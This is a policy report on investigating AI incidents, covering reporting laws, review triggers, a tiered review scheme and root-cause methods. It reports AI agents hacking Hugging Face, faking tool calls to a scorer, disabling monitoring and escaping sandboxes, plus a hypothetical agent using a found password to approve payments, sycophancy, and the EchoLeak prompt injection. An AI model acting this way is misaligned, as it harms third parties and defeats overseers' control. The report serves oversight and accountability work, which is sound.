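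Other proposals come closer to an investigation. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of 7 October would require developers to give qualified testers and auditors the access needed to investigate serious incidents, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. This would make METR-style inquiries mandatory, but the framework is not yet a bill. Anthropic has privately shared a draft bill that would require developers to report major incidents to the Commerce Department and undergo regular outside reviews. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the draft would also override some state laws on incident reporting.

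In November, more than two dozen House members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of AI incidents through its members' contacts in industry, government and intelligence. A caucus could keep Congress informed, but it has no subpoena power and no technical staff comparable to the NTSB's.

### Candour and accountability

A board with subpoena power can obtain documents, but it can't easily force people to volunteer what they noticed. Aviation addresses this problem by protecting people who report mistakes.

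In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely fly. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake and reported it to their company. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

The FAA set up a national reporting system in 1975, but pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976, NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns, and it has received more than two million reports.

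A pilot who breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension, though the FAA may still record the violation. This protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, or pilots the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years. With these exceptions, the FAA can learn from honest mistakes and still penalize reckless pilots.

A similar safe harbour for AI might waive a fine for a developer that reports a sandbox escape within three days and preserves the transcripts. Congress created a similar protection for reports of cyberattacks in 2022. The law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents to the government, and prevents anyone from using the report itself as evidence in court. Regulators and victims can still use the underlying facts if they obtain them in other ways.

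Critics of safe harbours worry that they shield negligence. A company could rush to report anything embarrassing and then claim immunity, and victims could lose access to the document that best explains what went wrong. The same dispute has arisen in medicine. A 2005 federal law made certain hospital safety records confidential, and Florida hospitals tried to use it to withhold incident reports from injured patients, who had a right to them under the state's constitution. Florida's Supreme Court ruled for the patients in 2017.

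The objection is strong against immunity for the underlying conduct but weaker against protection for a report or an interview. A victim of an AI agent's hacking needs the logs and the developer's internal warnings, which existed before the investigation and which a law could leave available to the courts. The victim loses less if the law protects only what an engineer later told the board, because the engineer might have said very little without that protection.

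Accountability can also come separately, through prosecutions and lawsuits. While the NTSB was investigating the door plug, the Justice Department opened a criminal investigation of Boeing, and passengers sued. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, worried that attention to factory workers' names would discourage them from talking, and promised to protect their identities. For AI, senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed making developers criminally and civilly liable if they fail to take reasonable precautions against hacking by agents they had reason to know were capable of it, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Their bill would increase the penalties for negligence, but also give a company's lawyers a stronger reason to tell staff to keep quiet. Passing it with protection for testimony would make more sense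 than passing it alone.

The comparison with pilots also suggests protecting people ahead of companies. NASA's system protects individuals who might lose their careers over one report, whereas a frontier developer has lawyers and can afford a fine. The person most like the pilot is an engineer who saw a warning and can't get a manager to act on it. The FRONTIER Act as introduced doesn't protect whistleblowers. Obernolte has a separate bill that would, but it has been with a House committee since May 2025, and as of late November 2026 the committee had not held a session to amend and vote on it.

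### Whether anyone acts on the findings

The NTSB has made about 15,000 recommendations since 1967, and it judges that recipients have acted satisfactorily on roughly 80% of them. This is impressive for a board that can't order anyone to follow them. But the figure relies on the NTSB's own judgment, and it counts a revised manual the same as a redesigned aircraft. It also doesn't separate out changes that recipients would have made without the recommendation.

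Expensive recommendations can take decades to carry out. In 1970, after a crash in Connecticut, the NTSB first called for automatic systems to stop trains before they collide. Congress required them on the main lines in 2008, after a crash in California killed 25 people, and railways finished installing them at the end of 2020.

In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. More than a year later, House committees were still drafting a bill to address dozens of recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), according to Roll Call's *Panels unveil aviation safety text as House sets vote on Senate bill* (2026). The NTSB supported a revised version, but most of the victims' families wanted tougher requirements to make sure the reforms were completed, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Revised House aviation safety bill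 wins NTSB support* (2026).

Hospitals provide better evidence on the quality of recommendations because they carry out so many root-cause analyses. Researchers often grade the recommended remedies by how much they depend on people remembering to behave differently. Strong remedies change the equipment or the building, for example by using a connector that won't fit the wrong tube, while weak ones retrain staff or rewrite a policy.

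Hibbert and colleagues (2018), in *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?*, graded 1,137 recommendations from 227 analyses of serious incidents at public health services in the Australian state of Victoria. They rated 8% of the recommendations strong, 44% medium and 48% weak. They found no strong recommendations in 72% of the analyses.

In *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, Kellogg and colleagues (2017) reviewed 302 root cause analyses conducted over eight years at an American teaching hospital. Training was the most common of the 499 proposed solutions, at 20%, followed closely by process changes. Several types of incident kept happening despite repeated analyses.

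Neither study measured how much safer patients would have been with stronger remedies. Some evidence comes from hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Staff used reviews of earlier suicides to write a checklist of physical hazards in psychiatric wards, such as fixtures that could support a noose, and the hospitals then removed those hazards. Watts and colleagues (2012) found that suicides on these wards fell from 2.64 to 0.87 per 100,000 admissions. The number of deaths was small, and the study had no comparison group, so other changes may have contributed, but a fall of two-thirds is encouraging.

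Hospital teams mostly investigate their own colleagues and have to live with the cost of what they recommend, which may be one reason they choose retraining. An independent board is freer to recommend expensive changes. It could still make weak recommendations about AI, such as telling a developer to train its model further against a behaviour or to remind staff to watch for it. Cutting a test environment off from the internet, or denying agents permissions they don't need, would be a stronger fix, more like the connector that won't fit. The board would also need someone to check that the developer had made the change. The NTSB has to do this mostly through correspondence.

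### Objections to an AI board

Few people can investigate a frontier model, and most of them could earn far more at a developer than in government. An AI board would probably have to hire outside experts for large cases, as Arnold and Llerena suggest, and some of those experts would have worked for the company under investigation or one of its rivals. The Cyber Safety Review Board faced a similar problem with its private-sector members, who had to withdraw from a review if they had a conflict of interest. Still, the UK's AI Security Institute has recruited enough specialists to test unreleased models, so a government can build this expertise if it pays for it.

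Developers also fear for their trade secrets. A board might see training methods worth billions of dollars, unfixed security weaknesses, and perhaps the model itself. Public bodies already handle comparable material, and the law limits the NTSB's disclosure of trade secrets. The risk of theft by hackers is harder to dismiss. Investigators could reduce it by working on the developer's premises and leaving the most sensitive material there, much as METR's staff did at OpenAI, though the board's investigators would have a legal right to be there.

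A better objection is that investigations are slow. The door plug investigation took 17 months, and the Cyber Safety Review Board's Microsoft review took about eight. A developer may replace a model several times in 17 months, so some of the final recommendations could concern systems that no longer exist. The NTSB partly avoids this problem by publishing preliminary facts, usually within about 30 days, and by making urgent recommendations before it finishes. An AI board would have to rely much more heavily on both. Findings about managers and test procedures should also stay relevant longer than findings about one model.

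A board's independence is less secure than it used to be. In May 2025, President Trump removed the NTSB's vice chairman, Alvin Brown, before his term ended, despite a law that allows removal only for reasons such as neglect of duty. A Supreme Court decision in 2026 weakened that kind of protection. A president who wanted to protect a favoured AI company could replace the members investigating it, though replacing them publicly would be more embarrassing than quietly declining to investigate.

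Trump also opposes compulsory oversight in general. On 14 September he called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), and argued that the government already had enough criminal and regulatory authority over AI companies. He has also warned that restrictions could help China. His June 2026 executive order set up voluntary government access to new models and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes. The White House accord of September left developers to police themselves with help from outside auditors.

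The concern about China is a reasonable argument against rules that delay the release of new models, but a much weaker one against a board that acts only after a failure and can't forbid anything. Some members of Congress worry instead that lawmakers don't yet understand the technology well enough to regulate it. Senator Rand Paul gave this reason in September when he blocked a Senate bill requiring kill switches and proposed a committee to study the risks, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). An investigation board would be one way to get that understanding.

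Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If Trump vetoed a bill to create a board, and every member voted, its supporters would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override the veto.

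## Which failures should trigger a review

An investigation board or inspector general would need a rule for when to open a case, but AI laws don't have one yet. California, New York, Illinois and the EU do have rules on which incidents a developer must report. These matter for reviews too, because officials can hardly examine an incident they don't know about.

### What the laws count as an incident

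California's SB 53 was the first of the three state laws. Its definition of a "critical safety incident", which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, has four categories:

- Model weights. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- Catastrophe. Harm results when a "catastrophic risk" comes true. The law defines this as a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done something on a short list, which includes carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evading its developer's control.
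- Loss of control. The developer or user loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- Deception. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Only the deception category can apply when nobody has suffered any harm.

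The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same four categories almost word for word. The EU's AI Act instead requires developers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents". The details are in a code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers can sign to help show that they comply.

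| Law | What counts | Harm required | Deadline | Recipient | Causal analysis or outside investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The four categories above | Yes, except for deception | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Neither |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same four categories | Yes, except for deception; a fall in the value of shares doesn't count as damage | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Neither |
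| Illinois' SB 315, from January 2027 | The same four categories | Yes, except for deception | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | The state emergency agency and the attorney general | Neither; a yearly outside audit from 2028 checks compliance |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious incidents, which under the code include serious cybersecurity breaches | Serious harm to health, property, the environment, fundamental rights or critical infrastructure, or a serious breach | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a cybersecurity breach | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The developer must analyse the root cause; no outside investigation |

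All three states also require a developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

New York and Illinois have improved on California's reporting deadline. A California developer has 15 days from "discovering" an incident to report it, which gives it some reason to put off deciding whether one has happened. In the other two states, the developer has 72 hours from when it knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has happened.

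The reports contain very little detail. A developer in any of the three states must give the date, explain why the event qualifies, and add "a short and plain statement" of what happened, but it doesn't have to name a cause. Officials must then "review" the report, but the law doesn't require them to do more than read it. The reports are exempt from public records laws, and the states will publish only anonymised summaries once a year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. This protects trade secrets, but another developer will probably learn little from a summary that leaves out which model failed and how.

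Of the three laws' provisions, Illinois' audit comes closest to an outside review of how a developer handles incidents. The auditor must check whether the company follows its published safety framework, which has to explain how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. An auditor might therefore notice that staff had ignored the procedure. But the audit happens once a year whether or not anything has gone wrong, so a particular failure would not prompt an outside investigation.

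### How the attack on Hugging Face fared

California officials decided that OpenAI didn't have to report the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office added that SB 53 was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

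Neither official named the deciding clause, but the wording makes three of the four categories fairly easy to rule out. OpenAI clearly lost control of its agents, but the loss-of-control category applies only when this causes "death or bodily injury". The same words rule out the model weights category. The agents also did two of the things on the catastrophe list, carrying out a cyberattack and evading their developer's control, but they injured nobody, and the damage was surely far below $1 billion.

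Whether the deception category applies is more debatable. METR and Redwood Research found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had faked tool calls. The exemption for evaluations probably doesn't help OpenAI much, because its test was designed to elicit hacking through one specified weakness, not deception of OpenAI. That exemption applies only to the deception category and is narrower than Mission Local suggests when it describes SB 53 as covering only incidents outside an evaluation. But the faked calls were small experiments aimed at the test's scorer, so OpenAI could reasonably argue that they didn't show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Snow gave his answer 16 days before the investigators published this evidence, so the office might decide differently today.

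A later episode would be a better test of the deception category. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A developer would find it hard to claim an evaluation exemption for agents in everyday internal use. But the developer is also the first to judge whether such conduct increased the risk of catastrophe, and it has an obvious interest in the answer.

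California and New York considered broader rules and then narrowed them. According to a California State Assembly analysis of SB 53, one amendment limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". That amendment presumably added the words "causing death or bodily injury". Without them, the loss of control at OpenAI might have been reportable in itself.

New York's original RAISE Act defined a "safety incident" by conduct. According to the New York State Senate text, the term included a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and the critical failure of technical controls, if the event also gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The attack on Hugging Face would very probably have qualified. But the governor negotiated an amendment that replaced this definition with California's, as the law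 firm Wiley describes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. She signed it on 27 March 2026, less than four months before the attack.

Illinois made the same choice even closer to the event. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and by 11 July OpenAI's agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers.

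GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that OpenAI did notify the authorities in Europe. The most likely reason is that the code of practice treats serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, as reportable even if nobody has died and the damage hasn't been quantified.

The EU's coverage is less certain than this suggests, because the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they are put on the market. Most of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model, so the duty to report may have depended on the few that were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. OpenAI may also have decided that notifying was safer than disputing whether it had to.

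On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack, even though the company was below the threshold. He alleges a public nuisance and a breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and take any profits from the risky ones. The case could bring out many documents, but it began four months after the attack, and Bonta has to prove that OpenAI broke the law. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a problem that every major developer has found. That objection has some merit and supports a fixed trigger, which would apply to every developer in the same way.

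### Four kinds of trigger

Measured loss is the simplest trigger to state. The US rule for bank failures sets the threshold at $50 million, while SB 53's catastrophe category requires $1 billion in losses or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A loss threshold directs effort to the failures with the largest losses, but it ignores near misses, however serious.

Severity triggers depend on how bad the event could have been. Wei and Heim's working definition of an incident covers this by including near misses. Aviation and the chemical industry have used similar rules for decades. Such rules are difficult to apply to AI because somebody has to estimate an outcome that didn't happen, and the estimate may require the investigation it is supposed to trigger. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents might have done worse. A regulator could use a rough substitute, such as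 the level of access the agent gained. An agent with administrator rights over a company's servers could have done a great deal of damage, whatever it actually did.

A conduct trigger lists things a model must not do, such as leaving a test environment, using somebody else's credentials or disabling a monitor. Reviewers can usually check the logs for these within days, without estimating anything. But a crude list would catch a huge number of trivial events. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model attempted to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in one set of tests, according to Asianet Newsable. Those tests were adversarial, and the model couldn't complete the task without escaping. At that rate, 100,000 runs would produce 1,500 incidents, from which Anthropic would learn only what the test was designed to measure. It would make more sense to trigger a review when a model crosses a real boundary, such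 as by entering somebody else's computer system.

A repetition trigger starts a review when events too small to matter individually form a pattern. A regulator could set a limit on the number of events or on their rate. Suppose a model deletes the wrong file in five of every 10,000 tasks. If its customers double their use, the number of deletions doubles although the model is no worse. If an update raises the rate to 20 in 10,000, something has gone wrong with the model, even if few people use it. A rate is therefore better for spotting a new fault, while a count is better for judging how many people it affects. Both need somebody to record small events consistently and recognise which ones are related.

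The table applies each trigger to four cases. The first two are the attack on Hugging Face and the incidents in Anthropic's security evaluations. In the third, OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. In the fourth, an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users until the company withdrew the update.

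| Case | Measured loss | Severity of what could have happened | Type of conduct | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Probably not at $50 million; no at $1 billion | Yes: agents spread through another company's systems | Yes | Yes: about 700 agents joined in |
| Anthropic's evaluation incidents | Probably not | Yes for Mythos 5, whose malicious package reached 15 outside systems; less clear for the others | Yes | Yes, once Anthropic had found all four |
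| Australian Medicare portal | Probably not | Depends on what the agents could have read or changed | Yes | Only if counted with OpenAI's attempts on other websites |
| GPT-4o update | No: nobody can add up the harm | Arguable: small risks to each person, but a very large number of people | No: the model broke into nothing and evaded nobody | Yes, if somebody was measuring flattery |

A loss threshold would probably have missed all four cases, which is a strong reason not to rely on one. A conduct trigger would have caught three of them with little room for dispute, but it would have missed the GPT-4o update because the model behaved badly while staying within its permissions. Only a repetition trigger would reliably catch that case, and only if the developer or an outsider were already tracking the right behaviour.

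The triggers also suit different decisions. Conduct is a good reason to start looking at an event, because reviewers can quickly establish what the model did. Severity is a better guide to how thorough the review should be. A loss threshold can serve as a backstop, so that a developer can't avoid reviewing a failure with very large losses by arguing that the model did nothing on the list.

### GovAI's case for near misses and internal tests

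Zaheed Kara wrote the brief for GovAI, an AI policy research institute, and published it on 18 September 2026. He argues that current rules don't reliably ensure that developers report serious failures, that independent people investigate them, or that the industry learns from them. His best evidence is that the public learned of the recent incidents from outsiders or from the developers' announcements, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws.

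GovAI makes seven recommendations:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to tell whose agent is responsible for an action.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Test safe harbours, to encourage early and candid reports.
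7. Require a plan to fix each failure, check that the developer carries it out, and make sure other developers hear the lessons.

The case for reviewing near misses is very strong. The three state laws mostly apply after someone has been hurt, but the most informative AI failures so far have not physically hurt anyone. If developers had to report only deaths and billion-dollar losses, officials would face the first serious accident without having studied the smaller failures that might have warned them of it.

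Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a proposal that would require reports of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, but keep reports of near misses and operational failures voluntary. This would be cheap and would encourage cooperation, but it would probably make reporting the attack on Hugging Face optional. Voluntary reporting works well in aviation partly because so many pilots take part that the system doesn't depend on any one of them. There are only a few frontier developers, so if one doesn't report, a large part of the evidence is missing.

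Developers already have some voluntary arrangements for sharing information. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), their industry body, distinguishes formal incident reporting from information sharing, in which a developer might informally brief a government agency on early findings from its own tests. The forum's members have also agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities with one another, although the Future of Life Institute (2025) found it unclear how this works in practice. These channels are probably useful for urgent warnings, but the public cannot tell whether a developer has used them.

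GovAI's second recommendation, on training, evaluation and internal use, would make the biggest difference in practice. Anthropic's four incidents and the attack on Hugging Face all began in tests. Developers also use their best models internally long before they release them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, points out that Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Any failure in those weeks would have involved a model that outsiders didn't know existed.

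SB 53 already covers internal use, and California's reporting form includes a question about whether an incident was associated with it. The law does not cover these incidents mainly because it requires an injury, so adding "internal use" to other laws would achieve little unless legislators also dropped the requirement for harm. The AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill, has the opposite problem because it would exempt structured tests.

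Developers run dangerous tests so that models fail in the laboratory and not in public. A duty to report every failure could discourage them from testing hard, which is a reasonable argument for treating tests differently. An exemption should therefore cover failures that stay inside the test, such as when a model attacks a fictional company as the test intended. It should not cover an attack on a real company, because the harm to that company is the same whether or not the attack began as a test.

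A reporting duty could also discourage developers from looking for old incidents. Anthropic found its four cases by searching its own records, and under a mandatory rule each discovery would have meant legal work and perhaps a penalty. GovAI's safe harbour would help, as long as it protects only companies that search and report promptly, not those that wait until an outsider finds the problem.

GovAI's recommendations on attribution and data would make the other five more practical. The researchers who found agents' posts on a German-language wiki had only circumstantial evidence that the agents were OpenAI's. With an identifying mark in its agents' traffic, OpenAI might have confirmed or ruled this out in a day. A duty to preserve data would need to cover the model as well as its transcripts.

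The brief's weak point is the phrase "sufficiently serious" in its third recommendation. There may be an enormous number of near misses, and the phrase leaves open which ones deserve an independent investigation.

### Whether reviewers could cope

OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents, according to an Axios report that Asianet Newsable summarised in October 2026. The incidents include models bypassing safeguards, escaping from sandboxes, hijacking websites and trying to evade monitoring. Some happened in real use and others in red-team tests, in which staff deliberately try to make a model misbehave. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was working through petabytes of agents' activity logs and admitted that it hadn't been as fast as it would have liked.

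Nobody could investigate each of these incidents as thoroughly as METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators estimated that they used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models to read the transcripts, which would come to $4 billion for 10,000 incidents. Three people also spent six days at OpenAI's offices. At that rate, 10,000 investigations would take 180,000 working days, or more than 800 people working for a year, not counting the time to write the reports.

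This is a serious objection to a full review of everything, but the $4 billion figure overstates the problem. The investigators spent roughly $300 on each of about 1,300 transcripts. Most of the incidents in Axios's count are presumably much smaller than the Hugging Face attack, and many may involve a single run. If each had one transcript of similar length, an AI model could read 10,000 of them for about $3 million, which a frontier developer could easily afford. The main constraint is the shortage of people who can check the AI's reading and work out what went wrong.

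The total also depends heavily on how people count. The attack on Hugging Face was one incident, or about 700 if each agent that joined counts separately, or roughly 17,600 if each automated action does. When Bonta sued OpenAI, he called the attack one of 80 known incidents, a figure that is hard to compare with Axios's tens of thousands. A rule would have to group events before counting them. One sensible method is to treat events as a single incident when they involve the same or closely related models and the same failed safeguard within a set period. Reviewers should be able to add related events to the group if they turn up later.

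### A tiered scheme

In practice, most incidents should get very little attention and a few should get a great deal. The illustrative scheme below assumes that all frontier developers together record 30,000 incidents a year after grouping, and that reading a transcript costs $300, as in the METR inquiry.

| Level | Incidents a year | What happens | Computing cost | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
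| Logging | 30,000 | The developer records standard details and keeps the transcripts | Part of the developer's normal costs | Mostly automated |
| Sampling | 3,000 | An outsider picks incidents at random, an AI model reads one transcript from each, and a person spends half an hour checking the result | $0.9 million | About 190 |
| Short review | 300 | Two people spend a week on each, with ten transcripts | $0.9 million | 3,000 |
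| Full investigation | 10 | Five people spend 60 working days on each | $4 million | 3,000 |

The total is about $5.8 million of computing and 6,190 working days, or around 28 full-time staff if each works 220 days a year. Even with managers, lawyers and support staff, the organisation would be small, about the size of the Chemical Safety Board. The number of full investigations is realistic, given that the FDIC's inspector general once thought the office could manage at most 14 bank reviews a year.

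Logs need to be uniform to be of much use. Each entry would record the model, the task, the boundary the agent crossed, the safeguards that were running, who noticed the failure, and how long that took. The developer would also preserve the records the agent couldn't have altered.

Random sampling checks whether developers describe their incidents honestly. If reviewers read 3,000 random entries and find no serious incident that the developer had labelled minor, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 entries is mislabelled in this way. A log of 30,000 entries could still contain up to about 30 such cases, or about 300 if the reviewers had read only 300 entries. Random sampling is good at exposing a developer that routinely plays down its failures, but poor at finding one exceptional case. These calculations assume that reviewers recognise a serious incident when they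 read one. Anthropic had a monitor that accepted the model's own reasoning, which suggests that reviewers who use AI to read transcripts should sometimes remove that reasoning first.

An exceptional case needs a rule that sends it upwards automatically. An incident would go to a short review if any of these was true:

- The model entered a system belonging to someone else without permission.
- The model disabled monitoring or falsified records, outside a test designed to provoke it.
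- The same minor failure exceeded a rate that the developer had set and published beforehand.
- Somebody outside the company noticed the problem first.

A failure should trigger a review if a user or another company finds it before the developer does. This trigger is unusual, but it would be valuable because the developer's monitoring has also failed in these cases, and a review should explain why.

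After a short review, an official would either order a full investigation or publish a reason for not doing so, as inspectors general must for smaller bank failures. The official would order an investigation if the incident could plausibly have caused serious harm, if staff had missed or overridden earlier warnings, or if the same failure had returned after a supposed fix. A loss above a set amount would automatically lead to a full investigation.

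Under these rules, the attack on Hugging Face would have gone to a full investigation almost immediately. Reviewers would have grouped Anthropic's four incidents together because they happened in similar exercises from the same contractor. A full investigation would probably have followed, since a malicious package had reached outside systems. The Medicare portal case would have received at least a short review, and the next step would have depended on what the agents could have done with their access.

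The GPT-4o update is the least certain case. Users' complaints could have triggered a short review, as could a published limit on flattery if OpenAI had set one. No developer can set a limit for every kind of bad behaviour in advance, so officials should also be able to open a short review on their own judgement.

Developers would have an incentive to keep incidents at the bottom level, for example by describing an escape as a configuration error or splitting one large failure into dozens of small ones. The penalties in current laws may be too small to stop this. Amendments cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California State Assembly analysis, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It might be more effective to increase the sample for any developer whose entries turn out to be misleading, and charge it for the extra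 work. There is some precedent for such a charge in New York, where large developers must pay for the office that administers the RAISE Act.

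## Whether the cause of a model's behaviour can be established

Reviewers have to explain why the model acted as it did. Most methods for tracing causes come from factories, missiles and aircraft, where investigators can usually examine the part that broke. These methods work fairly well on the people and software around a model, but investigating the model itself usually requires experiments.

### Three analyses of one failure

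Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers, and a manager has to approve any invoice above $10,000. On the last day of the quarter, while the manager is on holiday, an employee tells the agent to clear every overdue invoice by the evening. The agent finds the manager's password in a shared folder, logs in under her name, and approves and pays a $48,000 invoice that turns out to be fake.

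The simplest method is to keep asking "why". Toyota made this famous as the "five whys", though five is only a rule of thumb:

1. Why did the company lose $48,000? The agent paid a fake invoice.
2. Why did it pay without the manager's approval? It approved the invoice itself, using her login.
3. Why could it do that? Her password was in a folder that the agent could read.
4. Why was the password there? She had left it for a colleague who covers for her.
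5. Why did the colleague need it? The payment system has no way to delegate approvals.

The company adds a way to delegate approvals and deletes the file, both good fixes. But another team might have answered the second question by pointing to the evening deadline, and then rewritten the company's rules on instructions. A third might have asked why the agent treated a password it could find as one it was allowed to use, a question that leads to the developer's training. The method follows a single chain of causes, and people tend to stop at something they can fix themselves.

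A fault tree covers several chains at once. Engineers at Bell Labs devised it in the early 1960s to study how a Minuteman missile might launch by accident. The analyst puts the bad outcome at the top and works down through the events that could produce it:

- The company loses money to a fake invoice (this needs all three events below)
  - A fake invoice enters the queue
  - The agent approves it without authority (this needs both events below)
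    - The agent can get into a manager's account, through a password in a file or a session left open
    - The agent uses that access
  - The bank lets the payment through

The tree includes the bank, which was missing from the five whys. It can also be used to calculate the chance of a loss. If a fake invoice arrives in 10% of months, the agent approves blocked invoices itself 1% of the time, and the bank misses half of all bad payments, the chance of a loss in a given month is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.05%.

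That calculation assumes the events are independent, but they may not be. Fraudsters often send invoices at the end of a quarter, when staff are also telling the agent to hurry. If the agent breaks the rule 3% of the time under a deadline, the real risk could be three times higher. The tree also includes only the routes someone thought to draw, and agents are good at finding others. No handbook gives the rate at which an agent uses a stolen password, the way one gives the rate at which a type of valve sticks.

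The third method is a systems analysis of failed controls. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed the best-known version, CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory). Analysts list everyone and everything that should have kept payments safe, from the developer down to the payment software. They ask what each should have controlled, what information it had, and why its actions seemed reasonable at the time.

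Here they might learn that the company's IT staff opened the whole shared folder to the agent because the developer's setup guide recommended it. The manager's weekly list of payments didn't show who had approved them, so she overlooked two small invoices that the agent had approved in her name a month earlier. In testing, the developer had seen agents use other people's logins, but it hadn't warned its customers.

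Systems analysis is the best of the three methods for a report on cause and supervision because it routinely covers the people in charge. However, it produces a long list of faults without showing how much each one mattered. None of the three can show whether the agent would have used the password if there had been no deadline.

### Sorting the causes

Aviation investigators often use a checklist that classifies human causes at four levels, from a pilot's mistake up to the airline's organisation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, adapts this idea to AI with three kinds of factor. The table applies the framework to the fake invoice.

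| Factors | What they include | In the invoice case | Most useful records |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, and scaffolding (the code that connects a model to its tools) | Training that rewarded finished tasks | Standing instructions, scaffolding logs, system documentation, a log of changes to each version |
| Contextual | How the user defined the task, the tools, and the information available | The deadline, the password file, and access to more folders than the job required | The user's instructions, everything the agent read, and the tools' versions, permissions and errors |
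| Cognitive | Errors in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | Treating access to a login as permission to use it | The agent's reasoning text and its actions |

Cognitive errors come immediately before the incident, and the other two kinds of factor make them more likely. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan use "cognitive" as a label for visible flaws in what an agent does, without claiming that it thinks like a person. They also admit that the categories overlap, since a reward used in training is part of the system and defines a task.

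The 2025 EchoLeak case shows that establishing the cause of a model's behaviour can depend on access to its records. An attacker could email hidden instructions to a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot, and Copilot could then reveal confidential data without the user clicking anything. Researchers found the flaw, and Microsoft fixed it. From public information, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan could work out that Copilot's scaffolding had neither caught the instructions nor blocked the leak. They couldn't tell whether the model had mistaken the instructions for a genuine request or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. Logs or reasoning text might have distinguished these errors, but outsiders had neither. The two errors would probably need different training to correct.

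The framework is useful for identifying possible causes and for deciding what information a developer should keep. It covers management less well. The aviation checklist has separate levels for supervision and the organisation, but the AI version has no obvious place for a manager's approval of a risky test. Putting a suspected factor in the right category also does not show that it helped cause the incident.

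### Why reading the transcript isn't enough

A mistake that an investigator identifies by reading a failed run may also occur in successful runs. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites a well-known list of 14 failure types, whose compilers found that one type, poor checking of results, was also frequent in successful runs.

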